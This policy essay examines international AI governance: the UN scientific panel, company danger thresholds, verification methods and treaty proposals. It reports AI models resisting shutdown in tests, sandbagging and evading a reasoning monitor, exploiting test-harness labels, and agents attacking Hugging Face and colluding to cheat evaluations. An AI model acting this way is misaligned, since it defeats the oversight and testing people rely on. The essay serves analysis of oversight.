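The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and provided a secretariat at its AI Safety Institute. It agreed to keep the secretariat running until the report had a permanent international home (UK government, 2025). In the interim version, published in 2024, the British technology ministry said that the chair had "ultimate responsibility" for the report (DSIT, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, 2024). Participating governments nominated advisers, who commented on drafts but could not veto any of the text. The first full edition, published in January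 2025, was the work of 96 experts, and more than 100 contributed to the second, published in February 2026. *Time* reported that the United States withheld its support from the second edition.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader base. Advisers to the Secretary-General proposed it, governments promised it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025. Anyone could apply until the end of October (IISD, *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025)). The Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations (2026)). The panel's two chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

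| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | UN agencies and member governments | Britain, for the countries at Bletchley Park | The UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau, from nominations | The chair, with advisers nominated by governments | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints |
| Who has the last word on the text | Authors for the report, governments for the summary | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
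| How long an edition takes | Six or seven years | About a year | A year |
| What it covers | Climate change | General-purpose AI and its risks | Risks and benefits of non-military AI |

When the Assembly voted on the 40 names in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members cast no vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had links to a large state-owned bank. China voted in favour and asked the panel to make a core issue of capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*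 pointed out that American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia.

The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, therefore backs neither body, though individual Americans do take part. Two of the UN panel's 40 members are American and two are Chinese, and all of them serve in a personal capacity.

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and that richer countries refused. Nearly everyone agreed that large technology companies should not influence the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Governments also tried to keep the UN's technology office from running the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and for control of AI, but the head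 of that office now coordinates the secretariat. The resolution left the panel's procedures vague, so Britain urged the members to agree on rules for handling evidence and disagreements, and to publish them.

The panel's money came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. These donors have no formal power over what the panel writes. But a panel that depends on a few voluntary gifts could find it hard to plan beyond its members' three-year terms, and a government that disliked its findings could decline to fund it.

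### What the panel reported in July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first working sessions. It found that AI's capabilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In one study, the length of software tasks that the leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months.

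The panel wrote that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and could behave differently during them, which undermines the main way to check a model before release. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

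Ressa summarized the report for journalists as "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed" (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). Power is already highly concentrated. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025, and the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, compared with 15 per cent for China.

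Much of the report concerns benefits and present harms. AI has helped doctors in India screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. People have also used it to make sexual images of children, and several deaths have been linked to chatbots that agreed with whatever a distressed user told them. The report also has long passages on schools, crops and languages, which make any warning about extinction harder to find. It covers so much because many of the governments that voted for the panel have no AI industry and care more about these subjects. In the terms Cash and colleagues use, this breadth makes the report more legitimate, and more salient in most capitals, but less useful to someone deciding whether to slow the race.

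The panel did not cover military AI, because the resolution confines it to civilian matters. This omission matters a great deal for Harris's argument, because much of what governments hope to gain by racing is military. The panel can therefore tell governments about the danger, but not whether they would gain as much from racing as they think.

The speed of the work also led to errors. The executive summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent, uses 1940 as the starting year and refers only to the United States. The IPCC's slow reviews are designed to catch such errors, which are minor but can help a hostile government discredit the rest of the report.

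The two AI reports are also not independent of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* for several of its central claims. The same warning appearing in both is therefore not independent confirmation. If the earlier report was wrong on one of these points, the UN panel may have repeated the mistake to 193 governments.

### What governments did with it in Geneva

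Five days after the panel published its report, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The programme gave the panel an hour in plenary on the first morning (reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Bengio complained there that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating how fast and in what direction AI develops (ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

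The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard, but governments did not vote on the panel's findings or negotiate a text about them. The co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement: AI holds promise but has wide-ranging implications; countries are unequally equipped to develop and govern it; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone (UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). None of these points covers loss of control or the pace of development, although the panel had put both near the centre of its report.

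A government can agree that AI has implications and that children need protection without changing anything it does. Most of the delegations came from countries that want more AI, and for them the urgent danger is being left out. The panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The Dialogue at least included them. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel is due to present its next report.

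### Where the experts disagree

The panel's members affirm broad agreement with the report, but none had to endorse every point. Ressa told journalists that the panel had deliberately been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support. This makes the report hard to dismiss, but it also means the panel gives no numerical estimate for the largest question, which is how likely a catastrophe is.

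Experts have no agreed estimate of the risk. In 2023 AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 per cent. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording must have affected the answers. The researchers also asked some people when machines would outperform human workers at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and the second group's by 2116. Given how much the answers varied with the wording, few of these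 experts can have held a settled view.

Professional forecasters have not settled the matter either. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American organisation that studies how to predict rare events, questioned a panel of AI experts. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before the end of the century, that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. FRI used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to outdo nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its researchers have also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, these dates are decades away, whereas Dario Amodei was worrying in September 2026 about the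 next six to twelve months.

FRI has also tested whether discussion closes the gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it had people who were very worried about AI argue for weeks with people who were not. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Each side had heard the other's best arguments and knew its estimates, so Aumann's agreement theorem implies that they started from different assumptions or reasoned imperfectly. The two groups had fairly similar expectations for the next few years and disagreed mainly about what would happen later, so few near-term events could have shown either group to be wrong.

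Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, offer the most developed alternative to the view that superintelligence is close. They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from its spread through the economy, which they expect to take decades because companies, laws and habits change slowly. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than limit control of the technology to a few organizations.

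In *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they joined several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over much of its own development within a few years. Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until a system much closer to full human ability appears, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Neither thinks anyone has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. They also agree that AI should not control critical systems, that companies should be more open and that governments need to understand the industry better. They still disagree about how soon a system much closer to full human ability could appear and how quickly it would change the world.

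The UN panel's report contains points that fit both the expectation of rapid upheaval and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual change. Its members call AI agents that act on their own a "step change" for governance, but they also explain that factories had electricity for decades before it made them clearly more productive.

Experts who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about its effects. The panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers and superforecasters predicted how AI would affect the American economy under slower or faster technical progress. Most of the disagreement was among people assuming the same rate of progress, so even perfect information about next year's models would not have resolved most of it. Evidence of AI's effects so far does not settle the question either. In the United States, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations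 most exposed to AI fell by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish researchers found almost no effect.

The widely shared findings are mostly about the present. AI is improving quickly, tests are not keeping up, developers know much more about it than governments do, and nobody can guarantee control of a highly autonomous system. Experts disagree on whether or when such a system will escape control, how much AI will help a small group make a biological weapon, and whether it will make whole economies more productive. The panel says the extent of the biological risk is poorly understood.

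Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*), but this doesn't establish how likely such harm is. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could accept the statement, as could someone who puts it at one in five. In the RAND model, governments that agree on this finding still don't know whether the danger exceeds the gain from racing, so they could keep racing.

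### Proof that may come too late

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the evidence may arrive too late to act on. If they act early, they may impose costly rules against a danger that never appears.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, and L the loss if it strikes. A precaution costs K and works only if a government takes it in time. If the government waits, it will learn for certain whether the danger is real, but if it is real, there is a chance s that the proof comes too late. Acting now is the cheaper choice, on average, when

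p(sL + (1 − s)K) > K

If the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and the proof has a 50 per cent chance of coming too late, acting now is cheaper when the loss is more than 19 times the cost of the precaution. If the chance of late proof is only 10 per cent, the loss has to be more than 91 times the cost. If the chance of late proof is 50 per cent but the danger has only a 1 per cent chance of being real, the loss has to be more than 199 times the cost.

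All of these conditions are easy to meet when the possible harm is human extinction, so people who take that possibility seriously tend to favour early action. Waiting may be better if the harm is a wave of fraud or a bad year for young programmers. The calculation assumes that the precaution works and that delay does no harm beyond K. People who expect AI to cure diseases would also count the deaths that occur because cures arrive later.

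The three disputed numbers are the chance of the danger, its size and the chance of a timely warning. Scientific panels have concentrated on the first two. The third may be the most useful for them to study, because it depends on questions researchers can investigate now, such as whether a model that hides its intentions leaves any trace.

The panel's timetable makes a late warning more likely. In mid-July, about a week after the Geneva meeting ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The panel had just reported that AI systems misbehaved in laboratory settings, and this was a far larger case outside the laboratory. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the attack. By the end of November, developers had already released several new leading models. Governments can use an annual report to follow a trend across such releases, but not to decide whether to worry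 about the latest one.

### Faster reports and a look inside the companies

Both groups have tried to publish faster. Bengio's team released a "Key Update" in October 2025, between editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs at any time, and it has planned some on subjects including the environment, child safety and whether rules on AI work. Briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, so the panel would lose some credibility by publishing sooner.

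The exchange is probably worth it for a warning about a new kind of accident. But the panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so a shorter deadline does not help when there is none, as in the first days after the attack on Hugging Face. The logs of what had happened belonged to the companies involved.

This is the case for giving assessors privileged access to company data. The panel argues that outside evaluators need to see more of a model's inner workings, because some methods of detecting deception depend on measurements taken while the model runs. Such access would also help with the second half of the dilemma, since developers sometimes learn of a danger months before anyone publishes on it.

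But a scientific panel is poorly suited to receive companies' secret records. Scientists trust a finding because others can check it, and nobody could check a finding based on secret records. A company could also show the panel only the records that suited it. Some of the data would be dangerous to share among 40 people from 37 countries. Chatham House also notes that China will not open its models to outsiders. If American companies opened their records and Chinese companies did not, the panel would know much more about the dangers of American AI than about those of Chinese AI.

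Dividing the work would avoid some of this. Specialised testers could examine the models under confidentiality rules and publish their findings, and the panel could compare those findings and explain how much they prove. The panel would also benefit from routine accident reports. The European Union will require these from companies that sell high-risk AI systems, but there is no common international standard. The panel would still depend on how much the testers were allowed to see, and on companies honestly reporting accidents that no one else had noticed.

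### Whether the reports create common knowledge

When Ressa presented the panel's findings, she said, "This report is the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't ...". All 193 UN members received the report before the Geneva meeting. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, carried Bengio's warning about catastrophic harm in full. Xinhua published this version in English, so it is better evidence of what China was content for foreigners to read than of what Chinese officials believe. The website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report* in six languages, including Chinese, but the full text only in English and French.

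Each government can now be fairly sure that the others have the report, because diplomats from most of the world were invited to hear the same presentation in the same building. That is close to a public announcement, so the existence of the warning is common knowledge among governments, or at least among their diplomats. No one seems to have asked the ministers in charge of industry or defence whether they have read the report.

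Governments know that the others have heard the panel's account of the risk, but not whether they accept it. According to the panel's disclaimer, the report does not represent the official position of any government or of the UN. Chinese and American officials who read that control is not guaranteed do not learn from the report whether the other government agrees.

Governments approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence, in front of one another. This is slow and weakens the wording, but it creates a public record of their assent, which neither AI panel can offer. Still, governments can accept the science without wanting it to commit them to anything. In October 2018 they approved the IPCC's summary on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report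 and would agree only to take note of it.

Governments could get some of the same benefit while the scientists keep full control of the panel's report. Governments would separately approve a single page of findings on which experts already agree, such as that no one can yet reliably detect when a model is deceiving its testers. Chatham House warns that UN negotiations tend towards the lowest common denominator, and the page would probably be bland. It could still be useful, because the United States and China would each learn more about the other from a mild sentence both had approved than from a strong one neither had to answer. However, the United States would have to take part, and it has already voted against appointing the scientists.

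## Agreed danger thresholds and ways to check compliance

A developer can sincerely agree that "AI is dangerous" and release a new model the next day, because the statement does not distinguish that model from a harmless one. Similarly, if the United States and China both approved a statement that nobody can reliably tell when an AI model is deceiving its testers, neither government could use it to decide which models to hold back.

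A rule such as "no developer may release a model that can do X without safeguard Y" is useful because people can test for X and look for Y. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree that a developer has broken the rule. X is a danger threshold, a stated capability or event that should trigger an agreed response. Like the 2 °C goal for global warming, a danger threshold doesn't have to mark the point where disaster begins. But it restrains people only if others can tell who has crossed it.

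### From a test result to a release

AI companies began writing such rules for themselves in 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model is Critical at hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

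GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. One used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got full marks, but it may have memorized some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from a later year, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

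OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but that version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, compared with 34 for Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

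This evidence did not settle the matter, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's findings. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, and the choice was entirely its own. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, makes a recommendation, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

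The promised halt was only partial. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a pause only for work on Astra that did not meet the company's new security requirements. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached this point, but on 18 August it was still promising to revise it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold that day. OpenAI evidently had to comply with the Critical level's requirements while it was still working out what they were.

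On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared its safeguards sufficient. It began the release two days later. The version for ordinary customers completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack, while the version for vetted security workers completed 92 per cent. OpenAI also monitored Astra's use of tools for signs that it was exceeding its instructions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that these checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The threshold delayed Astra by a few weeks and changed who could use its most dangerous abilities.

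### Five companies, five kinds of threshold

Another company's rules might have led to a different decision about the same model. In 2025, Google DeepMind's test was whether a model could make a serious cyberattack ten times cheaper. Meta's was whether a model could break into a well-defended corporate network by itself, and whether the attack would be impossible without it. Anthropic had formal thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for hacking. xAI's main limit was that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions, which measures willingness to help rather than ability. Because a model could exceed one company's threshold but not another's, a developer would learn little from hearing that its rivals respected their own thresholds.

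Some thresholds also depend on what rivals release. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more careful than the rival. Fortune (2025) described this more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Even under the framework's narrower terms, the least careful developer could lead others to lower their safeguards. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and a rival released a model at 40, OpenAI could go from 90 to 41 and still comply, as long as it announced the change and judged the added risk to be small.

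The internal use of AI to build better AI, which worries Amodei, is subject to the weakest conditions. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. At that level, the framework requires only better security. OpenAI must halt development only at the Critical level, where AI research is fully automated or has sped up about fivefold for several months. OpenAI rated Astra below the High level, although Astra found and fixed 78 per cent of a set of real bugs that had each taken the company's researchers hours or days.

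Regulators may be able to bring these lists closer together. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and left it to be covered by its terms of service. But OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, hacking and weapons, the same four categories as in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI could adopt these categories without changing its mind about which dangers matter most.

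### The call for red lines

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several employees of leading AI companies. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to ban, and to enforce the bans. The organisers suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or building a system that can copy itself without permission, but left the choice to governments.

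The call was easier to sign because it left the lines open, but this postponed the harder work of agreeing on them. The two examples need very different kinds of checking. Testers can run a model in a closed environment to see whether it can copy itself, but no nuclear power would let a rival inspect its launch systems. The heads of the frontier developers did not sign. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Governments did not negotiate any limits when they met in Geneva in July 2026, five months before the call's deadline.

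### Tests that models outgrow or see through

A treaty that named a particular test would soon be out of date. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired both standard tests it used to identify a High level of hacking ability, because its models had become too good at them. It was considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level in biology for the same reason. A treaty could instead define the ability and let a technical body keep updating the tests for it, much as expert panels kept the Montreal Protocol's list of chemicals under review.

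The result can also depend on how the evaluator scores refusals. On a set of 60 questions about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the experts' 80 per cent. But it had refused to answer many of them, as OpenAI had trained it to do. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating what the model knew, the score rose to 90 per cent. Two governments that had agreed on the test and the threshold could still have disagreed about whether Astra had crossed it.

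Models sometimes find clues that the examiners left by accident. One of OpenAI's tests presented groups of five proteins, only one of which would bind to a target, without revealing how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred the number from the label "single_true" in the software around the test.

The most serious problem is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85 per cent to 69. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning detected fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI admitted that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, not whether it does so unprompted.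 But in another experiment, in which OpenAI had told Astra to attack a decoy, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning after merely being told that a monitor was reading it.

So tests are better at proving danger than safety, because a model that fails to break into a system may not have tried. OpenAI partly allowed for this in August, when it tightened its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level. A shared rule could do the same by treating every new leading model as over the threshold until its developer gives good evidence that it is not. This would be expensive for developers, and it would not settle who judges the evidence.

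### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test leading models by agreement with the companies, often before release. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes.

The British institute tested how well Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning, since a monitor can read only what a model writes. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could manage only those that take a person under four minutes. The institute had limited time and did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors. OpenAI released the model anyway.

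This kind of testing shows what a model can do during the weeks when testers have access to it. It reveals little about how the company uses the model internally or about the next model in training. A government needs some scarce, well-paid experts to do the testing. Few secrets are exposed, because testers can question a model without seeing the code or the numerical weights that make it work.

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, linked their institutes in a network in November 2024. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Kenya, but not China. They run some tests jointly, which helps each to trust the others' results. They can also test Chinese models whose developers publish the weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but only after the release, when it is too late to prevent it.

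### Outsiders inside the company

Amodei asked every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company for long periods and see how it trains and uses its models. They could check the internal uses that government testers miss. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what these evaluators could achieve and how much that depends on the terms of their access.

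In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report working at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Two of them are from METR and one is from Redwood Research. OpenAI had disclosed in July that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not released. In its summary of the investigation, Redwood Research attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to Sol. Most of the rest presumably came from the unreleased model, which no customer could have examined.

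The report made these facts common knowledge in the industry, and readers had more reason to believe it than if OpenAI had written it alone.

But OpenAI had agreed in advance to the scope of the investigation: the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Almost all the data the investigators analysed came from a single week. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine either. OpenAI could also remove information before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied.

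The American agency that investigates plane crashes has a legal right to the wreckage and the records, and an airline cannot limit it to one week of the evidence. An AI company has better reasons than an airline to worry about such access, because an investigator may see training methods that would be valuable to competitors. The company can protect itself by choosing whom to admit, narrowing the questions and reviewing the report, but each of these makes the findings less independent. A law could instead give a public body full access and punish its staff for leaks. That might satisfy American companies, but it would hardly satisfy a Chinese company deciding whether to admit American investigators.

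### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Mandatory incident reports are cheaper and do not require anyone to enter a laboratory. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it is not clear that OpenAI had to report it. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries. This protects companies' secrets but prevents the reports from becoming common knowledge.

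A developer can report only what it has noticed. A legal reporting deadline would not have helped in the days before OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Disclosure can still prompt others to look for similar incidents. Axios reported that Anthropic found break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September could serve a similar purpose between governments.

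Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has noticed and decided to hide. SB 53 protects them, and OpenAI lets its staff ask for summaries of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Relying on whistleblowers costs a government almost nothing, but whistleblowers may lose their careers, and an angry employee can make a false accusation that takes months to disprove.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose a secret project breaks an agreement, and each person working on it has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 per cent if 100 people work on the project, but 33 per cent if 20 do. AI is taking over more of the work of building AI, so a company may in future need fewer people to carry out a forbidden project, which would make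 whistleblowing less reliable.

### What monitoring chips can show

Large computing clusters are much harder to hide than code. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few factories and use a lot of electricity. Governments can look for these clusters using sales records, satellite images and data on power use. These methods work today and expose little beyond a data centre's size and location.

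Inspectors need to know how AI chips are being used, because the same cluster can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. For now, they would need regular physical access to tell the difference, and they might learn commercial or military secrets in the process. Researchers are trying to develop chips that can report how they are being used without revealing anything else, but an owner with physical control of a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it.

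Another idea works like a financial audit. As a developer trains a model, it regularly records the model's state and gives inspectors a coded fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing by itself, but the developer cannot change the record later without being detected. After training, the inspectors choose some stretches of it at random. The developer reruns them on a computer that both sides trust, and the inspectors check that the results match the fingerprints. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, checking 60 would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. The audit cannot detect training on chips that the inspectors do not know about, so it depends on their finding all the large clusters first.

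Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues examined ways to check compliance with AI agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School. They are fairly optimistic that states could check many kinds of agreement without revealing their secrets, but the more rigorous methods still need research and engineering. Two governments could start counting each other's large data centres next year, but an agreement about what happens inside them would have to wait for those methods or rely on inspectors.

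### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. It would last until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

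The treaty would set its thresholds by training computation, because nobody can predict from the size of a training run what the resulting model will be able to do. It would prohibit new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The maximum is strict enough that DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, exceeded it by a factor of about four. People could keep using existing models.

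Governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the prohibited level but about a week to pass the lower threshold, so someone could break the approval rule with a cluster too small for inspectors to visit.

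Software progress is a bigger difficulty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and sixteen unmonitored chips could do in a week what would now take them two years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two ordinary years of progress.

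The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the monitoring. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would watch them through intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. This is the weakest check in the plan, because a researcher can work on an idea alone with only a notebook. It might still slow progress considerably, since most ideas about AI have to be tested in large experiments.

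Scher and colleagues acknowledge their proposal's drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and computers, though Scher and colleagues think an unrestrained race carries a greater danger of tyranny. If a country went ahead with building superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and then disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues accept all this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable, but a government that put the chance at one in a thousand could understand the proposal and still reject it.

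They also concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and other modest measures. But delay would make their plan harder to carry out, because it is designed to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. They write that once using a model can cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive inspections. Ten months after they published the draft, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical at hacking. An agreement signed now might have to cover everyone who runs such a model, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

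## How national positions differ on the risk and on who should act

An agreement like MIRI's would depend on the United States and China wanting it. In 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November, agreed to hold talks on AI and promised a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But their governments described these agreements differently, and three days before the November meeting the United States tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can use. Many other governments have asked for firmer common rules, but few have a frontier developer to apply them to.

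### What each government fears, and what it fears losing

The Trump administration mostly names dangers from hostile people using AI. *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, lists cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements".

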